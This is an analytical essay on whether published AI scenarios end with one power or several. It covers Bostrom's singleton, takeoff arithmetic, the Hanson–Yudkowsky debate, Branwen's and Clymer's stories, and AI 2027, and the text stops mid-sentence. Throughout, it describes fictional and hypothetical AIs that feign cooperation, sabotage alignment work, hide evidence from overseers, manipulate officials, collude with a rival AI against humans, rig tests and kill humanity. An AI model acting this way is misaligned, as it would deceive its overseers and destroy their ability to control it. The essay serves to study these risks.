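# One Power or Many: How Published AI Scenarios End

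## What it means for a story to end with one power or many

An AI scenario is an account, usually step by step and often with dates, of how the world might change as AI systems match and then exceed human abilities. Researchers, company executives, economists and novelists have written them. The best-known recent one, *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, has had millions of readers, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Scenarios differ on dates, on whether humans survive, and on who holds power at the end, if anyone does. In some, one machine, government or alliance can overrule everybody else. In others, several rivals hold out against each other, or nobody is in charge.

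Polarity is the number of independent holders of decisive power in a world. The term comes from international relations, where scholars call the Cold War bipolar because the United States and the Soviet Union dominated it, and the 1990s unipolar because only the United States was left. For AI scenarios, it is enough to distinguish a unipolar world, which has one holder of decisive power, from a multipolar world, which has several, none able to overrule the rest.

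The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply this vocabulary to AI. Their "polarity problem" is the question of how likely it is that a single superintelligence ends up shaping the future, if at least one AI with general abilities and a drive for power comes to exist. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, defines the term more loosely: a scenario is multipolar whenever no single AI or agent takes over the world. That covers both a durable peace among equals and a free-for-all that leads to ruin, so readers can learn little from the label alone about how a story ends.

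### Bostrom's singleton

The standard term for the one-power ending, "singleton", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

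Under this definition, the agency can take different forms. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody else can thwart. Bostrom even allows for a singleton with no headquarters. For example, a moral code might tell its followers to favor other followers. Once enough people keep the code and can check on each other, holdouts do better by joining, and if the code is demanding enough, the whole world in effect acts as one agent.

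In a companion paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom adds "a stable alliance of leading powers" to the list of possible singletons. An ordinary treaty would not count as a singleton, because its members can leave when it suits them and so remain separate powers. A treaty body would count if it could stop any member from breaking the agreement and from secretly building the means to break it later. A story that closes with a pact between Washington and Beijing could therefore end with one power or two, depending on whether either side could still leave.

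A singleton could contain many independent agents with clashing goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might only guarantee security in the background, so that people hardly noticed it. But a singleton must have more power than the United States had in the unipolar 1990s, when it had no equal but could not tax France or take away Russia's nuclear weapons. Scholars call a world with no authority above the states "anarchy", and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a decisive advantage in AI as something that could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". A singleton is a hierarchy in this sense. In stories with space travel, a government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if independent colonies lie within reach.

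Bostrom treats the concept of a singleton as neutral between good and bad. Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that every participant would prefer to avoid. But if a singleton went wrong, there would be no other countries to outcompete it, take in its people or inspire reform, as there can be when a country is badly run today. Bostrom calls it an open question whether intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but thinks it more likely than not, partly because human organization has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond.

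### Why one ending can have several counts

In an invented case set in 2040, two states, Northland and Southland, have come through a long arms race. Each has its own parliament, currency and border, and their diplomats still quarrel over fishing rights. But both militaries handed control of their drones, missiles and network defenses to AI years ago, and a single AI now commands every weapon on both sides.

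This world has two powers if we count states and one if we count AIs. If we count the people who direct the AI, the number depends on facts not yet given in the story. It is zero if the AI takes orders from nobody, and one if an engineer in Northland secretly trained it to be loyal to him, in which case Northland's president has no more independence than Southland's. If we count the owners of land and factories, there may be millions. By Bostrom's definition, this world is a singleton even if the AI never says anything about fish, because the AI could stop any challenge and redraw the border at any time.

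In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects every country's military to become wholly dependent on AI for protection from everyone else's AI. She argues that if the systems running the American and Chinese militaries both had goals their developers never intended, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even without sharing a goal. The remaining powers would then include two or more AIs but neither government.

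Much disagreement about polarity comes from writers counting powers at different levels. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count AIs because they assume that superintelligences acting independently would be more or less the only ones shaping the future. If AIs stay obedient, their number matters much less, since a million AIs under one general's command amount to one power.

Other writers count states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others. The doctrine depends on the winner keeping control of the superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues also point out that a state could win the race and then become unstable at home, in which case a count of states would show one power even though the contest for power inside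 that state was unsettled.

That contest is the subject of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which counts the people who direct the AIs. It warns that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. Coups have always needed many soldiers and officials, who might refuse to go along, and an AI workforce trained to be loyal to one leader removes that obstacle. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), the pseudonymous writer nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure combines gut estimates with a simple model that also relies on them, so the breakdown is more useful than the total. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company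 add up to about 8%, which is lower mainly because the company would first have to get past its own government.

The remaining level is ownership. It matters most to people who expect AI to take over much of the world's work without upsetting the political order, a view that Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine". In its more extreme versions, humans take part in the economy only as consumers and holders of capital, so the number who hold capital matters a great deal. But property rights protect owners only while somebody enforces them, so shareholders with no means of defending their shares do not count as separate powers. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom warns that newcomers who become immensely powerful might rob the existing owners or get governments to write laws in the newcomers' favor.

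When the counts disagree, which one matters depends on who has hard power, meaning the ability to compel others by force or by controlling the machines they depend on. In the invented case, the AI has hard power and the two parliaments do not.

### Takeoff, lead and decisive strategic advantage

Many endings turn on timing. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Those who expect a fast one usually have an intelligence explosion in mind: AIs take over the research that improves AI, so each generation builds a better successor sooner. (Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "takeoff" more narrowly, for the time between an AI's creation and the point at which it acts on its own and can carry out an attack or a defense. Their conclusions about takeoff therefore don't carry over directly to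 everyone else's.)

A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. In *AI 2027*, the fictional front-runner, OpenBrain, is 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors. Real gaps looked similar in 2026. Cotra wrote in June of that year that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of each other.

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the speed of the takeoff. In a slow takeoff, it gives the leader a somewhat better product, while in a fast one it could separate an AI that works like a good engineer from one that outthinks every engineer alive. According to the dominance doctrine, the lead also grows, because once AIs do the research, whoever has the best AI improves fastest. Amadori and colleagues note the objection that research might run short of chips or electricity, and the reply that AI could help design and produce better chips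 too. The argument also depends on a separate assumption, that the leader can keep its work from being stolen.

A decisive strategic advantage, a term Bostrom coined in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the notion is relative, since a weapon that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. During the Cold War, for example, each superpower could devastate the other but not rule it. For AI to make domination possible, it would have to remove the other side's ability to strike back. Amadori and colleagues list ways writers have proposed to do this, including cyberattacks on retaliatory forces and missile defenses good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence.

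Some writers rely on the idea without using the term. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts a "decisive economic and military advantage" in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

A power can have such an advantage without having used it. In *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues worry about the period between gaining the advantage and using it, when a tiny group commands the world's only army of superintelligences and has to choose among options, some of which amount to taking over the world. The powers can also agree to create a singleton, even if none of them has a decisive advantage.

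Some people doubt that a slow takeoff could give anyone such an advantage. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) paraphrases their argument before disputing it: growth would be continuous and spread over many projects, as in the Industrial Revolution, trade and theft would spread inventions, and coalitions would form against any front-runner.

### Four questions for an ending

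These distinctions reduce to four questions that can be put to any scenario:

1. Who holds hard power when the story stops?
2. How many such holders are there among the AIs, the states, the people who direct the AIs and the owners of resources?
3. What keeps that number from changing?
4. Does the author think it will last?

Bostrom suggests that a singleton might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it block every internal challenge. An arrangement among several powers needs something else to make it last, such as the threat of retaliation or inspections that all of them trust.

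The fourth is easy to overlook, because a story can stop while several powers are still standing even though its author expects one of them to absorb the rest. People disagree about whether several powers can last at all. In the discussion of *Pause at least after unipolarity*, a LessWrong post, one commenter cites the AI researcher Richard Ngo's suggestion that one-power endings seem natural partly because centralized solutions are easier to imagine. The commenter connects this to Bertrand Russell's 1950 prediction that by 2000 there would be a global war, a world government or a population collapse, none of which happened. The reply was that history does tend toward a single power in the long run. Fifty years is a short time to test a claim about the long run, but Russell's failed prediction is a reason to ask what would cause power to centralize, in addition to looking for a trend.

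### The main texts

How to read a scenario's ending depends on whether the scenario is meant as a prediction or a recommendation. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* for "predictive accuracy" and say it is not a recommendation. *AI 2040* is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", although it does predict the effects of its plan. Largely the same team could therefore publish two very different endings fifteen months apart without contradicting itself.

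- *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, 2014: philosophical analysis and warning
- *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson, 2016: economic analysis
- *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano, March 2019: warning
- *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch, 2021: warning
- *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024: forecast and recommendation
- *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, October 2024: hopeful forecast and recommendation
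- *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, March 2025: recommendation
- *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025: forecast
- *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, September 2025: warning
- *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, January 2026: warning
- *AI 2040: Plan A*, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, July 2026: recommendation
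- "The Evitable Conflict", Isaac Asimov, 1950: fiction
- *Colossus*, D. F. Jones, 1966: fiction
- *Neuromancer*, William Gibson, 1984: fiction
- The Culture novels, Iain M. Banks, from 1987: fiction

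## One AI outruns every rival: takeover stories from Superintelligence to 2025

In the best-known route to a one-power ending, a single AI gets too far ahead for anyone to catch. One developer starts with a lead. Its AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement, and the gap widens faster than rivals can copy the work. The developer, or the AI itself if nobody controls it, then acts before anyone can stop it. This ending depends on every step. If rivals could copy the work quickly, for example, the same burst of progress would leave the world with several superintelligences.

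### How much a few months are worth

Suppose an AI's ability, on some agreed scale, doubles every d months, and the nearest rival follows the same path L months behind. The leader's ability is then 2^(L/d) times the rival's. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of one year, the leader is 2^(6/12), or about 1.4, times as capable as the rival. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes it 2^6, or 64, times as capable. The table shows the ratio for leads of three, six and nine months, which span the range *AI 2027* gives its fictional front-runner.

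| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 9-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| Half a month | 64 | 4,096 | about 262,000 |

Within each column, the lead in calendar time stays the same and only the pace of progress changes. So the leader doesn't need a longer lead, only for everyone to speed up while the rival still needs L months to reach the leader's current position.

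The effect is stronger if the pace keeps rising. If ability takes 12 months to double, then six, then three, and so on, a leader that stays three months ahead of its rival is 1.2 times as capable at month 12 and twice as capable at month 21, after three doublings. By the fifth doubling, early in month 24, it is 4.8 times as capable, and 17 days later about 17 times. On paper, ability becomes infinite at the end of month 24, so in practice something (chips, electricity, the difficulty of the remaining problems) would have to break the pattern first.

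A lead can also be measured in years of ordinary progress. If AIs make research go 50 times as fast as normal, a two-month lead equals 100 months of ordinary progress, or a little over eight years. If ability normally doubles every year, a two-month lead would make the leader about 1.1 times as capable as its rival at normal speed, and about 320 times as capable at 50 times normal speed. A rival without the speed-up would need more than eight years to repeat those two months of work, but one that had stolen the leader's AI could start from the leader's level.

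The formula also doesn't measure how much power a given level of ability would bring. A ratio of 64 might mean overwhelming force or only much greater skill at something like chess. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. He points out that a much larger growth in brain size and complexity before humans appeared did not give any animal control of the planet.

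### Bostrom's case for a single winner

Bostrom's 2014 book gave this route its standard form. The researcher Katja Grace led an online reading group through it, and *Superintelligence 6*, one of the group's posts, sets out Bostrom's model of how fast an AI improves:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort each gain in intelligence takes. Human researchers supply the effort at first, but once the AI does much of the research, the effort grows with the AI's intelligence. In the simplest case, effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant. Growth is then exponential, and the doubling time d is proportional to recalcitrance, so if AI research gets easier, the same head start puts the leader further ahead. If recalcitrance instead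 rises in step with intelligence, growth is linear, and the ratio of the leader's intelligence to the follower's shrinks towards 1.

Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. If competing projects are typically months apart, the leader would complete a fast takeoff before the next project began its own. According to chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, a machine that reached strong superintelligence months before the next one might have enough time to deal with its potential competitors and establish a singleton.

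*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* treats that speed as the critical premise, because a takeoff of days or hours would leave existing technologies and institutions no time to slow the AI down or check it. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7*, Grace (2014) raised a related difficulty about the "crossover", Bostrom's term for the point after which the AI itself drives most of its improvement. Before the crossover, most of the AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A leader would therefore reach the crossover with others close behind, and would have to gain nearly all of its lead afterwards.

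The same discussion considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with a modest share of world output. (10,000 times a billion dollars is 10 trillion, well below what the world produces in a year.) A 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another commenter objected that a project doesn't need to outproduce everybody if it can overpower the armies that matter, or steal faster than the world economy grows. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate the assets of any firm that became dominant. "Short of rapid changes," he wrote, "I don't see much reason to think of AI as exceptional." But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast change would produce a decisive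 strategic advantage, especially if it came as a surprise. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if the value of AI research suddenly jumped.

Bostrom's takeover sequence, as *Superintelligence 8* summarizes it, has four phases:

1. Pre-criticality: researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes more and more useful for improving itself.
2. Recursive self-improvement: the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and an intelligence explosion follows.
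3. Covert preparation: the AI makes a long-term plan while appearing cooperative.
4. Overt implementation: it carries out the plan, perhaps killing the humans at the outset.

No rival AI appears in any of the four phases because of how Bostrom defines the AI's "superpowers", which include strategizing, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization, including any other AIs. One superpower can also produce the others, since an AI that excels at AI research could build itself the social skills it lacks. The AI has these superpowers by the end of the second phase, so by definition it has already beaten its rivals. The argument for a single winner therefore has to come earlier, from the speed of the takeoff and the size of the lead.

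Whether a leader uses a decisive advantage may depend on its attitude to risk. A commenter on Grace's post suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in the years just after 1945, when no other country had nuclear weapons. A second commenter doubted this because the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. A third cited Bostrom's discussion of risk aversion, which suggests that a government with equal chances of global hegemony and destruction would probably hold back, while an AI with no aversion to risk might take the gamble.

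An AI might also take over with human allies instead of fighting everyone at once. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards, but disease and local rebels helped them. Kokotajlo, commenting on the same post, answered that an AI could have local help too. It might advise one side in a world war between human factions and turn out to be in charge when the war ended, in which case the world would look multipolar almost until then.

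### Hanson's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Six years before Bostrom's book, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one AI could leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky called this "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes the definition as "a fast, local increase in capability", where fast means weeks or hours. For polarity, the key word is "local", because it means the increase happens in one place.

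The posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) begin with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and uses them to make better tools, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history have been large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

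Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart's team showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood what the most powerful invention of the century could do years before almost anyone else, but the group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argues that this happened because most tools depend on thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

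Hanson also lists factors that determine how far the best competitor will be ahead of the second best. The gap tends to be large when past wins make the next win easier or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and small when firms buy inputs from each other, share standards, and leak information. History has examples of both. One form of life seems to have wiped out all trace of any other on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry were spread far more evenly. Hanson thinks this is mainly because information has come to leak more easily over time, which he finds encouraging.

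This argument is about concentration and is compatible with very fast growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting gradual change, in which many people invent things over decades or centuries and build on each other's inventions. But the growth rate that Yudkowsky disputed in the debate was an economy doubling every month. At that doubling time (d = 1 month), the table gives a ratio of 512 for a nine-month lead. Hanson's many-power future depends on leaks and trade keeping leads far shorter than nine months.

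Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was missing its most important part, a way to redesign the brain that does the inventing. Humans, including Engelbart's team, had improved their tools and science but not that brain. Evolution similarly produced cats that did not redesign evolution. In each case the process doing the improving stayed nearly fixed while its products got better. An AI able to rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part, so each improvement could make it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky answered the worry that every step might be exponentially harder than the last by arguing that natural selection, working at a roughly constant rate, did not need exponentially more time for each step towards humans.

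Hanson called this an untested theory and said he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. He also noted that Yudkowsky hadn't yet said what the theory implied for inequality during the transition. The second complaint is more serious for polarity, because explaining why growth would speed up doesn't explain why it would speed up in only one place.

Yudkowsky's comments contain two partial answers. The first is that competitors built on very different designs would have less use for each other's leaked secrets. The second is that many people can use the same good design but not the same computers, so an AI that took over the poorly defended machines on the internet might then defend them against other AIs. This would deny rivals the means to compete even if every secret leaked.

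Kokotajlo's 2019 post on soft takeoff tried to show how a single winner could emerge without a sudden jump. In its model, every research project can use all public innovations plus its own private ones. Suppose the leader makes 12 innovations a month, nine rivals make ten each, and everyone publishes half. The public pool grows by 51 a month. The leader can use those plus its six private ones, 57 in all, while each rival can use 56. The leader's advantage over each rival therefore grows by one innovation a month, even though the rivals together make 90 and the leader makes 12.

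Secrets would have to stay secret for this to work. Kokotajlo argues that if technology moved 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, leaks and spying would speed up much less, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. A three-year lead at that pace would equal 30 to 300 years of the Industrial Revolution. By Kokotajlo's reckoning, the strongest state has several times in the past 300 years been able to defeat the whole world of 30 years before. (Late in the process he values a six-month lead at 15 to 150 years, which implies that progress has by then become 30 to 300 times as fast.)

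Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo replies that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project. He also thinks that rivals joining forces against the leader would find it hard to organize shared research, and that a coalition which succeeded would in effect be one project with its own decisive advantage. He put the chance of some project or AI gaining that ability at 30% or more, even in a takeoff of this kind. But he later added a note that the original argument "made a big mistake", so the post's mechanism is more useful than its estimate.

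### Three stories with one winner

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, published the short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* in 2022. The story opens in a world full of AIs. Companies run many specialized models, an incident caused by an earlier system, FluttershAI, has already led to international limits on training, and a government laboratory has the largest model, LevAIthan. The winner, HQU, comes out of a routine experiment at a company called MoogleBook, in a training run about a hundredth the size of LevAIthan's. By luck, the run produces an ability that researchers thought would need models at least 100 times larger than the largest in existence. HQU therefore starts with a small insight that nobody else has, but far less computing power than LevAIthan.

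HQU, soon renamed Clippy, makes up the difference by taking over other people's machines. Within a week it has used about 100,000 times as much computing as the original experiment, and 1,000 times as much as the largest run anyone else has done. In Branwen's story, the computing used in the largest runs doubles every 18 months, so a 1,000-fold increase would ordinarily take about ten doublings, or 15 years.

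LevAIthan is the one rival that might have stopped Clippy. Its builders pass its work through human checks, which makes it safe but slow. In its first full analysis, LevAIthan advises them to shut everything down, but they rerun the analysis to make sure, and Clippy destroys LevAIthan in the meantime. Later, law-abiding companies go offline in an internet lockdown while Clippy's scattered copies keep running. By then there are 1,000 copies of an improved version, each able to act alone or combine with the others. They amount to one power only because they share a goal, and they never come into conflict in the story.

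Branwen wrote the story to show that a very fast takeoff was imaginable using known kinds of neural networks, and it does not argue that a single winner is likely. In fact, researchers in MoogleBook's European division find that the same breakthrough could happen in a much broader range of models than anyone had realized, so other laboratories would presumably have had their own lucky runs before long. Clippy ends up alone because it needs only a week, which is too short a time for a rival to appear.

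In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), the winning AI starts inside a leading company. Joshua Clymer is an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research who used to work at METR, according to The Trajectory's *Where Human Civilization Might Crumble First*. The story begins in early 2025 with models that can operate computers. A self-improvement loop at the company produces a far more powerful successor, U3, which automates the company's research. People there have doubts about U3's goals but largely ignore those doubts because of intense commercial and geopolitical competition, so rivals affect the plot even before U3 meets any.

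U3 becomes superintelligent, gains covert control of its makers' infrastructure and later spreads to rival nations. This spread doesn't create a second power as long as U3's copies keep working together. The loop explains U3's lead but not why another company wouldn't start its own a few months later, so the single winner is best read as an assumption of the plot.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The middle part of the book tells the story of Sable, an advanced reasoning model. According to SuperSummary, the story opens as a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable in a world that already has earlier AIs. None of the others is as smart as Sable, so they never become powers in their own right. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that the book presents the story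 as one example of how disaster might happen and says nobody can know for sure. Of the three stories, though, this is the only one whose writers have defended the choice of a single winner.

### Why only one Sable?

One objection is that leading AI companies tend to be close together, so a story in which Sable has no near-equals looks contrived. Yudkowsky and Soares respond on the book's website, in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* They acknowledge that AI experts sometimes describe competitors as not far behind, and cite a report by the research group Epoch AI on how far open models trail the best closed ones. They answer that similar systems can have very different effects. If each neutron in a nuclear chain reaction produces 0.98 new ones, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to less than one after 500 generations, but if each produces 1.02, they grow to about 20 million.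 The brains of humans and chimpanzees are also similar in some sense, yet only humans built a technological civilization.

Their best guess is that a boundary of this kind separates today's AIs from ones that can develop their own technologies. Yudkowsky's 2008 case rested on an AI rewriting its own code, while the newer one rests on a single AI crossing this boundary first.

The authors' real examples support only part of this. They say that AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player on even terms, and ChatGPT were each more or less alone in their class when they came out, but also that several others later caught up with ChatGPT. A threshold explains why the first AI to cross it would suddenly be in a different class from its rivals, but it doesn't keep the second from crossing soon afterwards. To stay alone, the leader has to finish its work or block the others before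 its lead runs out, so the arithmetic of L and d applies again. Sable would have to stop its competitors, which ChatGPT did not do while it was ahead.

The authors also chose a single AI because it is easier to write about. If many companies improved their AIs in lockstep, the story would need factions and internal politics, which they expect would distract readers. They think such a world is possible but don't expect it to change the later stages of the story much, because a group of AIs could carry out a plan to gain power at humanity's expense just as one AI could. They think AIs that coordinated would leave nothing for humans unless at least one of them already cared about us.

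*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post connected with the Foresight Institute, a funder of technology research, disputes that general outlook without discussing Sable. It complains that most plausible scenarios with short timelines lean towards one power: governments take over AI companies in the hopeful versions, and a single AI breaks loose in the frightening ones. The post argues that a single organization in control would probably spend less on testing its AI for deception than an ecosystem of competitors would. Having many developers might therefore catch a system like Sable earlier. Rivals who expected one project to win soon could also attack first, which would interrupt the sequence before its last step.

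The post also describes how AI research could speed up without any one AI getting far ahead of the others. Under "Comprehensive AI Services", many specialized systems each do a limited task, including building new services, and the intelligence belongs to the whole collection. The post acknowledges that few detailed scenarios offer this alternative to the single-winner stories, and it calls for more.

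The reply from Yudkowsky and Soares would still apply if the specialized systems ended up working together against people. But it concerns whether humans survive, which is a separate question from polarity. If several misaligned AIs took over together and none could overrule the rest, humanity would have lost and the world would still be multipolar. The book's main argument doesn't depend on Sable being alone. Only the boundary argument gives a reason to expect a single winner, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that the boundary may not exist.

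## AI 2027: two endings and who rules in each

*AI 2027* has a fast takeoff and a front-runner with a lead of some months, like the single-winner stories, but it produces two superintelligences, one American and one Chinese. In both endings, the two AIs make a deal and have a third AI enforce it. The endings differ in what happens to people and governments, and the happier one leaves open who is in charge.

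### The position in September 2027

OpenBrain, the fictional company that leads American AI development, builds a series of AIs called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, each of which does more of the research behind the next. China starts to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026 and gathers it around one company, DeepCent. Early in 2027 China steals Agent-2. In July, OpenBrain's American competitors are still catching up with the AI that OpenBrain had in January.

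By August, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's computing power for AI, DeepCent has 10%, and the other American companies together have about 50%. OpenBrain's AIs speed up its research on algorithms by a factor of 25, and DeepCent's speed up its research by a factor of ten. DeepCent is two months behind, and at those rates it needs five months to repeat two months of OpenBrain's work, so the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink.

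In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human, running as 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 is misaligned: its goals are to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain. Researchers find suggestive but inconclusive evidence of the misalignment. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been sabotaging the work, and probes of its internal activity pick up a lot of thinking about deception and takeover.

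A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo in October. The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, which must decide whether OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4. The main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members switching their votes would change the outcome.

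### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain applies some quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. In November 2027 Agent-4 finishes Agent-5, built with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5, which share one memory and work almost as a single mind. They are soon better at office politics than anyone at the company. They know what evidence would make the committee slow down, and they make sure it never appears.

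DeepCent is now three months behind OpenBrain. China's General Secretary fears that an American AI could topple his government and that the AIs might be misaligned, so he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop while winning, and the race continues.

By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. Agent-5 has no robot army yet, but it has influence over the people who command the human one. It could perhaps stage a coup at this point, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it sticks to lobbying and trading favors. AI 2027 describes December as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

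In early 2028 only DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, with somewhat different goals, and the two agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 then tells the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. The American commanders are uneasy about taking humans out of the loop but go ahead, and both countries set up special economic zones where AI runs the factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

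In 2029 the superintelligences propose to end the arms race they started by having both countries replace their AIs with Consensus-1, a successor that the two sides design together. Its goal is supposed to be the flourishing of America, China and everyone else. America swaps out its chips in a public ceremony, and China does something similar. The deal is a real compromise, but it is between the AIs. Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both "and has no rival".

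Consensus-1 then waits, because waiting makes success more certain. Most diseases have cures, poverty ends, and the Dow Jones passes one million. By early 2030 the robots have filled their zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. For about three months it builds around them. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone without symptoms, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. (Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that this would be far harder if humanity had comparable technology for its defense.)

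### The slowdown ending

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share. Researchers question isolated copies about their past work and catch them in contradictory lies, so OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its lead.

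The President makes up for this in November 2027 by combining American AI efforts. Using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, the President in effect closes the AI projects of the next five American companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders agree partly because they get a place in the new structure. The Oversight Committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President.

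In December, OpenBrain and DeepCent have AIs of about equal ability. But OpenBrain has five times the compute, and China wants a mutual slowdown badly enough to consider war. Talks fail because neither government trusts the other to keep an agreement. By January 2028, OpenBrain has an aligned AI, Safer-2. DeepCent suspects its own AI is misaligned. Slowing down would put it further behind, so it picks a quick fix that sounds plausible.

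In February, Safer-3 speeds up research by a factor of 200, and DeepCent's AI does so by a factor of 150. Safer-3 sets out three options for the Americans: hold back and let China win, race until they can crush China, or make a deal. The President chooses to race. Safer-4, the first American superintelligence, arrives in April. Tests suggest that it is aligned, though AIs wrote most of them.

At a summit in June, American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. Chinese leaders suspect a trick, but they use their own computers to run tests that Safer-4 designed. DeepCent-2 passes, perhaps because it is in charge of security on those computers. In a note, *AI 2027* considers whether a lie detector could have settled the matter and concludes that China wouldn't trust one built by American AIs, and that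 Chinese AIs might rig their own.

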